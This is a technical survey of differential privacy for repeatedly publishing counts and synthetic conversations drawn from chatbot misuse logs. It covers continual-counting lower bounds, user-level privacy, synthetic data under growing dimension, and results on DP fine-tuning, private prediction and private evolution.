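Suppose that, at least half the time, a counter's error stays below k/2 in all T answers. Divide the series into blocks of k steps. For each block, imagine a stream in which one event occurs at every step of that block and nothing happens at any other time. At least half the time, the published total for that stream first passes k/2 inside the block. Removing the k events leaves an empty stream, so by group privacy the total for the empty stream must also first pass k/2 inside that block with a probability of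 at least e^(−kε)/2. But it can first pass k/2 in only one block, so the probabilities for all T/k blocks cannot add up to more than 1. Therefore

T/k ≤ 2e^(kε),

which forces k to be at least about ln(T)/ε when T is large. For 365 releases at ε = 1, this rules out an error below 1.5 and nothing more.

The tree's largest error over a whole series grows with (log T)^2, and for sixteen years it was unclear whether a much better counter existed. Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, proved that none does for pure guarantees. They also proved that with a fixed, sufficiently small delta, the largest error must grow at least as fast as (log T)^1.5, which the tree with Gaussian noise achieves. Harrison and Leeman settled the remaining cases. They showed that when delta is below 1/T, as practitioners usually recommend,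 a tree with Laplace noise has the best possible growth rate, so permitting a nonzero delta that small does not improve the rate. Upadhyay (2026), in *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting*, credits the proof in the first version of Harrison and Leeman's paper to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Harrison and Leeman's proof turns an accurate counter into a method for finding a hidden change. It takes a random stream of zeros and ones, repeats each digit k times, and flips one of the blocks. A searcher who knows the flipped stream compares its running totals with the published ones, which the counter produced from the original. The gap between them shifts by k at the flipped block. The searcher looks for the shift by splitting the series into quarters, then repeatedly splitting one of the quarters the same way. With an accurate counter, this search would succeed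 far more often than group privacy allows, so a private counter cannot be that accurate. This lower bound on error holds even if the developer has the whole stream before publishing anything.

These theorems concern very long series. With the constants in Harrison and Leeman's proof, the main bound applies only when T times the larger of epsilon and delta is at least e^5500. It therefore doesn't rule out a better counter for 12 or 365 releases, as the matrix square root shows.

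### Questions that cost more than counting

For some statistics, continual updates require much larger errors than a single release. *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2022) considers records with d yes-or-no labels. In a misuse log, each label could stand for one kind of misuse, and the developer could publish the number of conversations so far that involve the most common kind. One conversation changes this number by at most 1, so publishing it once requires an error of only about 1/ε, however many kinds there are.

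Publishing the maximum after every conversation is much harder, because each kind can become the most common in turn. Once enough phishing conversations have arrived to put phishing first, the published maximum reveals the phishing count. Later conversations can do the same for every other kind, so the noise has to protect all d counts. Jain and colleagues proved that with a small nonzero delta, the error must be at least about the smaller of √d/ε and (T/ε²)^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors and the trivial limit of T. For a million conversations at ε = 1, the cube root is 100.

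That cube root comes from balancing two errors. Suppose the developer recalculates the maximum after every r conversations and repeats the old answer in between. The repeated answer can be off by up to r. With T/r recalculations, the noise is about √(T/r)/ε. The two errors are equal when r = (T/ε²)^(1/3). When d is small, tracking each kind with its own tree is better.

A monthly schedule avoids most of this penalty, because researchers already accept that the figure is up to a month old. Recalculating the figure twelve times with Gaussian noise requires only 3.5 times the noise of calculating it once. The penalty would be much more serious for a public dashboard that updates with every conversation. Jain and colleagues found nearly the same penalty for naming the most common kind, a selection task that also occurs inside methods for generating synthetic data.

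Working in real time can itself make a task harder. *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) considers an alarm that must sound by the time k events have occurred but stay silent while there are fewer than k/2. It proves that at ε = 0.1 and a small enough δ, no algorithm can do this with 99% reliability over T steps if k is at most half the logarithm of T. A real-time counter's error must therefore grow with log T even when the stream contains very few events. If the complete stream is available from the start, the error need only grow with log* T, the number of times one must take a logarithm before the result drops to 1 or below, which is at most five for any realistic T.

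Cohen and colleagues point out that rare events with frequent updates are common in practice, giving the example of view counts for unpopular videos. Counts of a new kind of misuse would also be low and frequently updated. However, the real-time penalty is small compared with ordinary noise. The limit would be around ten cases for an alarm that checks every minute for ten years, while one Laplace count at ε = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 14. With twelve monthly checks, the limit is below two.

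### When one person appears in many periods

The counters above rely on each person contributing only once. Dwork and colleagues called the resulting guarantee event-level privacy because it hides a single event. User-level privacy has to hide everything a person contributes, such as all twelve contributions from someone who misuses the chatbot every month for a year.

Suppose each user contributes at most one flagged conversation a month, and the developer allows a rho of 0.24 for someone active all year. If the developer releases each month's count separately, each count has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5, and the sum of all twelve has noise of 17.3. Publishing only the year's total would require the same noise of 17.3, because one user could change that total by 12. Releasing the monthly counts therefore makes the year's total no less accurate. At their least accurate point,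 the more elaborate designs have more noise, 19.2 for the matrix square root and 30.4 for the tree. The tree has the most because a user active every month changes its eight-month sum by 8. For a log with many returning users, separate monthly releases are the better choice even for researchers who want running totals.

The developer can avoid this problem by counting people instead of conversations. If it publishes the number of users flagged for the first time each month, every user appears in only one monthly figure, however often they return. Event-level methods then give a user-level guarantee. In the earlier case of 50 persistent users and 450 new ones each month, the number of different users flagged reaches 5,450 after a year. With the matrix square root, the developer could publish that running total every month with noise of at most 9.3, at a rho of 0.02 for the whole year. The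 developer would have to keep a record of which accounts it had already flagged, and the figures would not show whether flagged users continued or stopped the flagged activity.

Dwork and colleagues also gave a general method for quantities that only rise or only fall within a fixed range, such as the share of a fixed group of accounts that have ever been flagged. The mechanism repeats its last answer until the true value has moved by a set threshold, and it adds noise to both the comparison and the new answer. With a threshold of five percentage points, the answer should change only about 20 times, even with daily updates. The noise depends mainly on the number of changes instead of the number of days. The method preserves user-level privacy if the original calculation had it. They also showed that reasonable accuracy is impossible with user-level privacy for quantities that can rise by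 a large amount many times.

Dong, Luo and Yi returned to user-level continual observation in 2023. As Andersson and colleagues note in their work on edit-neighbouring streams, they introduced a separate symbol for steps at which no data arrive. Distinguishing no data from a zero matters for the share of conversations that are flagged, but not for a count of flagged conversations, since a harmless conversation and no conversation both add zero to the count. A frequent user with no flagged conversations still lowers the share every month, so a user-level guarantee has to hide their harmless conversations as well.

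## Synthetic datasets that are updated over time, and the cost of dimension

The counters above repeatedly publish one kind of number, but a synthetic dataset must be useful for many questions at once. No differentially private dataset can give accurate answers to every possible question, so the developer must choose which properties of the logs the synthetic records should preserve.

The developer could choose a set of counting queries to preserve, such as the share of conversations that are both in Portuguese and flagged as fraud. A query that combines two attributes is called a two-way marginal. Or the developer could try to preserve all smooth statistics. To do this, it represents each conversation as a point in a space, with similar conversations close together. A statistic is smooth if moving a conversation changes its value by no more than the distance moved. The usual measure of error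 is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the real points would have to move to become the synthetic ones, under the best possible matching. If this distance is 0.05, the average of any smooth statistic differs by at most 0.05 between the real and the synthetic data.

The developer must also decide whether to extend January's synthetic users in February, giving each one another month of activity, or replace them with a new dataset. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Continual Release of Differentially Private Synthetic Data from Longitudinal Data Collections* that if a developer recalculates everything from scratch each time, the error over T releases is roughly √T times that of a single release, and the datasets can contradict each other. For example, the number of synthetic people who have ever been unemployed for six months could fall from one release to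 the next, which is impossible in reality. Extending old records prevents such contradictions, but the developer can then never correct a record once it is public.

### Synthetic users who persist

In the setting that Bun and colleagues study, every person reports a value in every period, and the guarantee covers a person's whole history. The simplest value is a yes or no, such as whether the developer flagged a user that month. Their first algorithm preserves every pattern within a window of fixed length. With a three-month window there are eight patterns, from 000 (never flagged) to 111 (flagged every month), and the algorithm works as follows:

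1. Each month, count the real users with each pattern over the latest three months. Add Gaussian noise with variance (T − k + 1)/(2ρ) to each count, where k is the window length and ρ is the budget for the whole series.
2. Add the same number of fake users to every pattern, so that noise is very unlikely to push a count below zero. This number is public, so researchers can subtract it later.
3. For the first release, create synthetic users to match the noisy counts.
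4. In later months, make the new counts fit the existing users. Everyone whose last two months were 11 must now become either 110 or 111, so these two counts have to add up to the number of such users. If they don't, change both by half the difference.
5. Pick at random which of these users to flag in the new month.

The corrections do not accumulate errors. After step 4, the error of a new count is half the sum of four independent errors: the new noise in the two counts and the existing errors of the two patterns they came from. If each of the four has variance σ², the new count's error also has variance 4σ²/4 = σ², apart from rounding.

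In the running example, suppose 50 of the 500 flagged users are the same people every month. With a rho of 0.24 for the year, each pattern has noise of about 4.6, so the developer can show that roughly 50 users were flagged three months in a row. Separate monthly counts with the same budget have noise of 5, and the developer cannot use them to distinguish 50 persistent users from none.

Each month added to the window doubles the number of patterns, and each pattern needs its own fake users. For a 1% chance of failure, the formula of Bun and colleagues requires about 22 fake users for each of the 8 patterns in a three-month window. With a twelve-month window, it requires about ten for each of 4,096 patterns, or about 40,000 fake users among 200,000 real ones. A shorter window doesn't support questions about longer periods. In a simulation with 25,000 people, the error rose substantially when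 Bun and colleagues asked about four-month patterns in data built for three.

Their second algorithm estimates how many people have had at least b flagged months so far. It runs a separate private counter for each b, and each person affects each counter at most once, when they reach b flagged months. The algorithm then adjusts each noisy total so that it never falls and never exceeds last month's total for b − 1, since nobody can gain two flagged months at once. Finally, it flags enough synthetic users to match the adjusted totals. For n people over T months, the error as a share of the population grows like √T/n, apart from logarithmic factors. No method can do much better, even one that publishes only once, at the end.

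Bun and colleagues tested both algorithms on US Census Bureau survey data showing whether each of 23,374 households was in poverty in each month of 2021. They set rho to 0.005 for the whole year, a quarter of what the running example uses each month, and ran each algorithm 1,000 times. On average the answers matched the true poverty rates, but the fixed-window answers did so only after they subtracted the fake households. At this rho, the noise in the count for each three-month pattern is about 32 households, or 0.14% of the sample.

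These results are good, but the synthetic data contain only one yes-or-no value per person per month. The method extends to more categories, although ten kinds of misuse plus "none" would give 1,331 possible three-month patterns. The method also assumes a fixed population, whereas a chatbot constantly gains and loses users.

### Conversations as points in a space

He, Vershynin and Zhu (2024), in *Online Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation*, replace the synthetic dataset at every step and aim to preserve all smooth statistics. Their data are points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The privacy guarantee covers a single point, which here represents one conversation.

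The algorithm starts with the whole cube as a single region. Whenever the number of conversations t reaches a power of two divided by ε, it cuts every region in half. There are then about εt regions. At ε = 1, an average region therefore holds only one or two conversations, and smaller regions would contain almost nothing but noise.

Each new region gets a private counter, which (for d of at least 2) counts only conversations that arrive after the region is created. A conversation therefore affects one region of each size that exists when it arrives, and none of the smaller regions created later. This keeps the conversation's total privacy loss below ε even if the series never ends. The algorithm gives more of the budget to the smaller regions, where the data are sparse.

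The noisy counts may be negative or inconsistent, so the algorithm raises negative counts to zero and adjusts the rest until the counts for the two halves of each region add up to the count for the whole. It then places the required number of synthetic points anywhere in each of the smallest regions, so two successive datasets may have no points in common.

For d ≥ 2, the expected Wasserstein distance is at most a constant times

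log(t) · (εt)^(−1/d).

Releasing data continually adds a factor of log(t) to the error bound. *Private Synthetic Data Generation in Bounded Memory* (2024) reports that even for a single release of n records, the best possible error rate is n^(−1/d), and that an earlier method achieves it. For 200,000 conversations, the natural logarithm is about 12. This factor is not trivial, but it grows very slowly, and it covers releasing a new dataset after every conversation.

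Adding dimensions reduces accuracy far more. With 200,000 conversations and ε = 1, the algorithm can halve its regions 17 times. In two dimensions, that divides each direction into at least 256 parts. In 100 dimensions, 17 cuts can divide only 17 of the directions in half, so the counts contain no information about where the conversations lie along the other 83.

| Dimension | Rate for 200,000 conversations at ε = 1 | Conversations needed for a rate of 0.1 |
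|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 0.89 | 10^100 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. An error of 1 is the full width of the space, and a developer could achieve 0.5 without using the deployment logs, by placing every synthetic point at the center. The guarantee is therefore uninformative in 100 dimensions, and numerical representations of text often have several hundred. *Intrinsic-Dimensional Wasserstein Guarantees for Private Synthetic Measures* (2026) notes that d must be at most log n (about 12 here) for any meaningful accuracy, and calls the rate "practically worthless" even for moderately large d.

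Raising epsilon from 1 to 10 removes nearly all privacy protection but only improves the rate in 100 dimensions from 0.89 to 0.86. A developer who responds to poor synthetic data by increasing epsilon could therefore give up the privacy guarantee while barely improving the data.

### Preserving chosen tables

A developer can avoid most of the cost in accuracy by preserving only certain queries. Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation*, list the best possible error for records with yes-or-no attributes. When the set of queries F is small enough, the largest error, as a share of the records, is about

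√(|F| · ln(1/δ)) / (nε),

which doesn't depend on the number of attributes except through the number of queries. With 100 attributes there are 19,800 two-way marginals. For 200,000 conversations, ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6, the formula gives an error of 0.26%, again without constants. Preserving all smooth statistics in the same number of dimensions was hopeless. Still, 0.26% is about 520 conversations, which is too inaccurate for a rare misuse.

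Kumar and colleagues built a method of this kind for data that arrive over time. In each period the algorithm starts from its previous synthetic dataset and repeats three steps:

- **Select.** It privately picks the pair of attributes whose table is most wrong in the synthetic data. Comparing with the complete real data would let an old record influence every later choice. The algorithm therefore compares with the previous synthetic data plus the new real records, so a record influences the choice only in the period when it arrives.
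- **Measure.** It updates a private counter for the chosen table with the new records. For periods when it didn't choose that table, it fills the gap with values from the synthetic data.
- **Fit.** It adjusts a statistical model of the records to match the measurements and generates a new dataset.

Kumar and colleagues compared the new method with independent releases, in which a standard algorithm generates synthetic records from each period's new data alone and adds them to the earlier ones. They used San Francisco eviction notices since 1997, with 22 attributes, and a well-known census dataset that they sorted and fed in 50 records at a time. The table gives the average relative error over all pairs of attributes in the last ten periods, with independent releases first and the new method second.

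| Data | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evictions, weekly | 145% / 60% | 69% / 44% | 33% / 27% | 21% / 26% |
| Evictions, every two weeks | 77% / 40% | 35% / 29% | 20% / 22% | 16% / 22% |
| Census records, 50 at a time | 56% / 32% | 40% / 32% | 33% / 19% | 24% / 17% |

The new method helps most when epsilon is small and each release contains few records. Independent releases can be better when each release has more data or the privacy is weaker. A month of chatbot use would supply far more than 50 records, so the gain from linking the releases might be small. The errors are also large for data this simple, partly because relative error gives a rare combination as much weight as a common one.

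For the counters, Kumar and colleagues simply added up the noisy values from each period, because their streams were not very long. They also tried a two-level counter on three of the streams, with mixed results. On the census records, it was typically better than simple addition when ε was 1 or more, but worse at 0.5. For weekly evictions at ε = 0.5, it reduced the average relative error from 60% to 25%, but other measures of error got worse, and neither counter was clearly better.

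### Why accurate synthetic records can be hard to compute

The optimal error rates hold when computing time is unlimited. Ghazi and colleagues note that all known algorithms that achieve these rates for arbitrary queries take time exponential in the number of attributes. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 10^30 possible records.

Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan showed in 2011 that there is probably no efficient general way to generate accurate private synthetic data. Their proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. *Efficient Algorithms for Privately Releasing Marginals via Convex Relaxations* (2013) states that, under this assumption, no private algorithm running in polynomial time can generate a synthetic dataset that keeps the error on every two-way marginal below a certain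 fixed level, even if the number of records is any fixed power of the number of attributes.

The idea behind such proofs is easiest to see in an earlier one from 2009. It relied on digital signatures, according to *Computational Hardness of Private Coreset* (2026). Suppose every real record is a message with a valid signature, and one query measures the share of records with valid signatures. That share is 100% in the real data, so an accurate synthetic dataset must contain validly signed records. An efficient algorithm cannot forge a signature, so it can only copy a real record, which violates privacy. Ullman and Vadhan showed how to break a check of this kind into small constraints that two-way marginals can express.

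This difficulty is specific to synthetic records. A computer can add noise to 19,800 percentages almost instantly, but finding records that match all of them may be infeasible. *Faster Private Release of Marginals on Small Databases* (2013) gives an algorithm that answers such queries within a time limit that, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm that produces synthetic data could meet. If researchers need only certain tables, the developer could publish those tables with noise added.

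Another approach is to weaken the requirement. *Covariance's Loss is Privacy's Gain* (2021) presents an efficient algorithm that preserves most but not all low-dimensional marginals. This is risky for misuse research, because the inaccurate marginals may be the ones that matter. *Private sampling* (2021) mentions the option of requiring accuracy only for typical data.

Ghazi and colleagues restrict the queries instead. They draw a graph that links each query to the attributes it uses and measure its treewidth, which is how far the graph is from being a tree. Their algorithms achieve the optimal error in time that grows exponentially with the treewidth but only polynomially with the number of attributes. The treewidth is low for questions about country, region within country, and city within region, but high for questions about every pair of 100 attributes. A developer that agrees with researchers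 in advance on a modest list of tables might therefore avoid the problem entirely.

### What the structure of text changes

All these limits are for the worst case, and real conversations are far from it. He et al. point out that the worst case for the dimension rate is data spread evenly through the cube. Nearly every random string of words is gibberish, so real conversations occupy a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

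If the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface, the surface's dimension can replace d in the rate. *Differentially Private Low-dimensional Synthetic Data from High-dimensional Datasets* (2023) gives a method whose accuracy depends on this intrinsic dimension. For 200,000 records at ε = 1, the rate rises from 0.09 for an intrinsic dimension of five to 0.54 for twenty, and nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of chatbot conversations.

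A stronger reply is that a pretrained language model already produces grammatical, plausible conversations, so the developer doesn't need to use privacy budget to learn English from the logs. The developer only has to learn from the logs which plausible conversations occur and how often. Private evolution, the method in which real conversations vote for similar synthetic ones, relies on this. According to *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026), any analysis of the method has to account for the pretrained model's properties. Under the paper's assumptions about the model, the error bound is much better than n^(−1/d), although convergence can still be slow if the intrinsic dimension is moderately large.

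The original paper on the method, *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023), estimates that the method should find every cluster of private records much larger than √(d · log(1/δ))/ε. In 100 dimensions, with ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6, that threshold is about 37 records. The threshold grows only with the square root of the dimension, so a group of 500 similar conversations might be visible where the worst-case rate gives no guarantee. But the argument assumes that each cluster consists of identical copies of one record, whereas real users phrase the same request in many ways.

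The reply convincingly explains why private text generation can work at all, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Private Evolution Converges* (2025) observes that most methods that are competitive in practice have no accuracy guarantee, and that methods with guarantees tend to be less practical in high dimensions. Pretraining is also likely to help unevenly, because a model can generate ordinary requests well, but a new kind of misuse may not resemble anything in its training data. The logs would then have to supply more of the information. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much of the cost of dimension remains for text.

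### Generating valid text without end

*Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, April 2026) addresses text directly and needs no assumptions about pretraining. It starts from a game that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, in which a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known list, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time. After each string, the generator must produce one of its own. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings are new and belong to the chosen language.

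Mehrotra and colleagues prove that a generator can always succeed while its entire output satisfies pure ε-differential privacy under continual release. The guarantee covers a single string in the input. Their algorithm counts the revealed strings missing from each candidate language and gives lower priority to those missing many. It then generates strings that the highest-priority languages have in common.

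The algorithm checks the private data less and less often, at steps 1, 64, 729 and so on through the sixth powers. After 200,000 strings, it would have made seven checks. At the k-th check it examines k languages, with Laplace noise that grows as k³. The privacy loss of that check is proportional to k/k³ = 1/k², so the sum of the losses is finite.

For some lists of m languages, a private generator needs on the order of m/ε strings before it is reliable, while a non-private one needs only one. This lower bound applies even to a generator that publishes just once, so here too repeated release is not the main reason that privacy requires more data.

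Identifying the language is much harder than generating from it. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that no private algorithm can identify the language in general if one language on the list contains another, because the adversary can reveal the strings that distinguish them too rarely for a private algorithm to rely on them. If the strings are independent random draws, a private algorithm can identify the language for exactly the lists where a non-private algorithm can.

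The positive result has limited relevance to deployment logs because it requires only that the generated strings be valid. If the language is the set of all realistic conversations, a generator could succeed by producing only conversations about recipes. To measure how common a scam is, researchers need a generator that also reproduces the proportions in the logs, and the theorem does not cover that.

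## How private synthetic conversations are made, and how much of the logs survives

The three main methods for generating private text that reflects what the logs contain all start from a language model trained on public text. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that each method takes an ordinary way of producing text and adds privacy protection to the one repeated step that uses the sensitive data. That step is the update of the model's parameters in DP fine-tuning, the choice of the next word in private prediction, and the selection of the best candidates in private evolution. The total privacy loss from a monthly series of releases depends on which of these steps uses up the privacy budget.

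### Fine-tuning on the logs

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In ordinary training, the developer feeds the model a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the example becomes more probable. It then moves the parameters along the average gradient and repeats this with the next batch. The private version, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), works as follows when the privacy unit is a user:

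1. Draw a random batch, which each user enters independently with a small probability.
2. Compute one gradient per user and shorten any gradient longer than a limit C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.

After clipping, one user can shift the sum by at most C, so each step is a Gaussian mechanism, like the noisy count of flagged users. The privacy losses from all the steps add up.

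Suppose the developer with 200,000 users trains for 3,000 steps on batches of about 512 users. If every step added the full 1/(2σ²) to rho, staying within rho = 0.02 would require a σ of 274. Random batches greatly reduce the privacy loss, because a given user appears in only about eight of the 3,000 batches and a tester doesn't know which ones. Under Rényi accounting, which includes this effect, a σ of about 1.1 is enough for the same epsilon of 1.07.

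Even this much noise is large in total, because it is added to every parameter separately. With ten million trainable parameters, the noise vector in one step is about seven times as long as the longest possible sum of 512 clipped gradients. Training can still work because the gradients that many users share point in the same direction over thousands of steps, while the noise is drawn afresh at each step and partly cancels out. Developers can improve the ratio of signal to noise by using larger batches or by training only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA.

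Once training is over, generating text is post-processing, so the developer can sample any number of conversations without further privacy loss, although Ponomareva and colleagues warn that adding more brings diminishing returns for models trained on them. The developer can also put a label such as "fraud" in front of each training conversation and later generate as many conversations with that label as researchers want. To reproduce the proportions in the logs, the developer needs a private count of each label, which uses a little more of the privacy budget. Some of the budget can also be reserved for using the real conversations to choose which synthetic ones to keep. With a total epsilon of 10, the survey suggests 9 for training and 1 for this selection.

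For a monthly series, the developer could train a new generator from the public model for each release. Each would then reflect a single month, and a regular user's privacy loss would add up to the usual rho of 0.24 over a year.

It could instead continue training last month's private model. That model is already a private output, so starting from it adds no privacy loss, but the new training steps add as much as before, so the yearly total is again 0.24. The quality should be better, because the model has already learned what conversations with this chatbot look like. But old patterns can persist. If a scam stopped in January, February's generator may still produce it, and researchers could mistake it for a current one.

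Sampling January's model again in February costs no privacy at all, but the new text contains no information about February.

Privacy losses are harder to account for if the starting model was not trained entirely on public data. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a developer that adds private synthetic data to a general model's training data, then privately fine-tunes that model on newer data from some of the same people. Those people's privacy losses add up, even if no record appears in both rounds. An AI developer that trains its chatbots on synthetic conversations would have to check every new base model for this overlap.

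### Choosing each word privately

Private prediction generates synthetic conversations without changing the model's parameters. The developer makes many copies of a prompt, each containing a different real conversation and asking the model to write a similar one. For each copy, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The developer limits how much each copy can affect the result, combines the predictions, and draws one token with enough randomness to satisfy differential privacy. The developer then adds that token to every copy and repeats the process.

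This requires no training, so the first results arrive quickly, but every token draws on the logs and uses up privacy budget. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 private examples yield about 25 synthetic ones of 200 tokens each at an epsilon of 10. Some variants check whether the model would have predicted nearly the same token without any private data, and use more budget only where it would not. This helps because grammar and common phrases determine many of the words in a sentence.

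An epsilon of 10 corresponds to a rho of about 1.35, nearly 70 times the running example's monthly budget of 0.02. Larger batches can make up for the smaller budget, because each conversation then has less influence on the combined prediction. By a rough calculation, batches of 8,200 users would give text of the same quality within the monthly budget. The 200,000 users would fill 24 such batches, enough for about 600 short texts a month. The batches' privacy losses don't accumulate, because each user is in only one batch (parallel composition).

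Private prediction doesn't produce a private model that the developer could reuse the next month, so each monthly update starts from scratch and uses privacy budget for every token. If researchers ask in May for a hundred more examples from April's logs, generating them uses more of the budget, whereas a fine-tuned generator could supply them without further privacy loss.

### Voting on candidates

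Private evolution needs even less access to the model, since the developer only has to be able to request text from it. The version for text works like this:

1. Ask a public model for a large pool of candidate conversations, without using any private data.
2. Convert every candidate and every real conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts.
3. Let each real conversation vote for the nearest candidate, and add noise to the vote counts.
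4. Keep the candidates with the most votes, have the model rewrite each one several times, and return to step 2.

Only the votes use private data, so the whole privacy budget is split among the voting rounds. If ten rounds share a total rho of 0.02 and each user gets one vote per round, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 15.8, so a candidate needs several dozen votes to stand out from it.

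For a monthly update, the developer can include last month's synthetic conversations in the starting pool without any further privacy loss. If two rounds of voting are then enough, the noise falls to 7.1 at the same rho. The pool also needs fresh candidates, because rewriting old conversations is unlikely to produce examples of a new kind of misuse. Private evolution could also suit a log that keeps growing, since the developer can count each conversation's vote as soon as it arrives and then delete the conversation. Ponomareva and colleagues know of no work that has tried to generate private text this way.

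### What 500 flagged users can support

On the lowest reading of the survey, fine-tuning requires 10,000 privacy units, which is 20 times the 500 users flagged in a month. With 450 new flagged users a month, as in the earlier example, the developer would need almost two years to collect 10,000 different users, and the generator would then mix scams from that whole period.

Training one generator on all 200,000 users, with labels, formally meets the requirement. What the model learns from ordinary conversations would also help it generate those of flagged users. But a batch of 512 would contain only 1.3 flagged users on average, so the model would have very little signal, relative to the added noise, from which to learn what is particular to their conversations.

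By the same rough calculation as before, if the developer used private prediction on the flagged users alone, it could generate only about 18 tokens a month at this budget. That is roughly a dozen words, which is too little to be useful.

Private evolution is the only one of the three methods that Ponomareva and colleagues consider workable with fewer than 1,000 records. If the flagged users' votes were split among ten candidates, each would get 50 votes, about three times the noise. If they were split among a hundred, each would get five, too few to distinguish from the noise. The developer could therefore publish a few broad types of misuse and rewrite each many times, if the public model can write such conversations.

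### A test with facts that no model had seen

Most published experiments can't show how much of the private data such methods pass on. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. The public model may have already learned what the test measures. The task may be so simple that text in the right style is enough to do well on it. And researchers often generate the text with a large model and then train a much smaller one on it, so the smaller model could improve just by learning from a better model.

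Their benchmark removes all three. It has two collections of about 200,000 training records each in the version they tested. The first describes 600 invented creatures, loosely based on Pokémon, with made-up names, sizes and battle statistics. Each fact in the main test appears in about 200 records. The second consists of news articles published after the models' training data ends. A typical question is who refereed a cricket match between India and Pakistan in September 2025, which at least 648 articles answer. The main news test uses questions that at least 200 articles answer.

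Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on the records, sampled a synthetic collection from it, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on that collection. They then asked the trained copy short factual questions. They used Google's Gemma 3 models with one and four billion parameters. The private runs used batches 16 times as large as the non-private runs did, and about five times as much compute. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the larger model. It gives both figures where the paper's main text and detailed tables disagree, with the figure from the main text first.

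| Training data | Creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Real records | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic, without privacy | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7 or 3.78 | 20.55 or 25.89 |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.86 or 2.92 | 5.79 or 19.64 |

Synthetic text itself preserves facts well, since the non-private version kept nearly everything. Adding differential privacy removed almost all of the knowledge about the creatures. Even at an epsilon of 100, which provides no meaningful protection, the model answered at most one question in seven correctly.

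The disagreement between the figures matters only for the news at ε = 10. A score of 5.79% would mean that training on private synthetic data made the model perform worse than it did with no training, while 19.64% would be a small gain. The 19.64% figure is more plausible because it is close to what the same model achieved in a related experiment described below.

Private synthetic text preserved style much better than facts. For the text about creatures, MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are overall, fell only from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10. Two halves of the real collection score 0.87. For the news, MAUVE fell further, from 0.74 to 0.43. The private text about creatures looked right and covered the right kinds of attributes, but most of the specific values were wrong. A developer who checked only overall similarity could easily overestimate how useful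 a release is.

More supporting records improved accuracy. The next table shows the larger model's accuracy on the news by how many articles contain the answer, using figures from the detailed tables.

| Articles with the answer | Questions | No training | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 200 | 560 | 14.1 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 65.5 |
| At least 400 | 266 | 14.7 | 25.2 | 36.5 | 80.5 |
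| At least 600 | 133 | 16.5 | 28.6 | 47.4 | 88.7 |
| At least 800 | 54 | 16.7 | 40.7 | 63.0 | 94.4 |

Each row includes the questions in the rows below it, so the gains in the first row come partly from the best-supported questions. When Liu and colleagues grouped the questions by number of articles instead, training on private synthetic data began to outperform no training only at around 600 articles.

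To check privacy, they also asked the models about creature facts that appear in only one record. At ε = 10, the larger model answered 0.8% of these correctly, about the same as without training. But even training on the real records raised this only to 5%, so the check is weak evidence of how well DP protects such facts.

These results are for record-level privacy at an epsilon of 10 or more. The running example protects everything a user wrote in a month at an epsilon of 1.07. Liu and colleagues did not test that setting, which is almost certainly harder. Ponomareva and colleagues advise against fine-tuning at epsilons below 1 because the quality will be bad. A developer might therefore want to raise epsilon to 10 for each release, but with Gaussian noise, a regular user's epsilon would then be about 46 after twelve releases.

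### Where the facts get lost

Facts could be missing from the synthetic text because the private generator never learned them, or because it learned them but didn't include them in its output. To find out which, Liu and colleagues trained the question-answering model privately, directly on the real records. For the larger model, accuracy on the creatures was 4.26% at ε = 100 and 2.53% at ε = 10. On the news it was 27.50% and 21.25%. These scores are close to those for synthetic data in the detailed tables, so most of the loss happens during private training. Giving researchers the private model instead of its text would therefore help very little with facts of this kind.

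Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping may be responsible. The model assigns low probability to rare words such as names and numbers, so they produce long gradients, which clipping shortens the most. The small recovery from a tenfold increase in epsilon is some evidence for this, because raising epsilon reduces the noise but leaves the clipping in place. But clipping shortens a record's whole gradient, including the part from which the model learns style. Nearly every record about a creature also contains names and numbers, so it is not obvious why clipping would harm facts more than style.

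Another possible explanation is that all 200,000 records share a style, while only 200 contain a given fact. A training run with clipping but no noise would help separate these explanations. Liu and colleagues did not report one, and they present the role of clipping as a hypothesis.

Private evolution did worse than private fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues ran ten rounds at ε = 10 with the smaller model and generated 20,000 synthetic records for each collection. A model trained on these records answered 0.2% of the questions about creatures correctly, compared with 1.0% for a model not trained on them. For questions about the news, the figures were 9.2% and 9.6%. The synthetic articles described creatures that were not in the collection, or old news about Taylor Swift. A version of the generator trained to follow instructions did no better.

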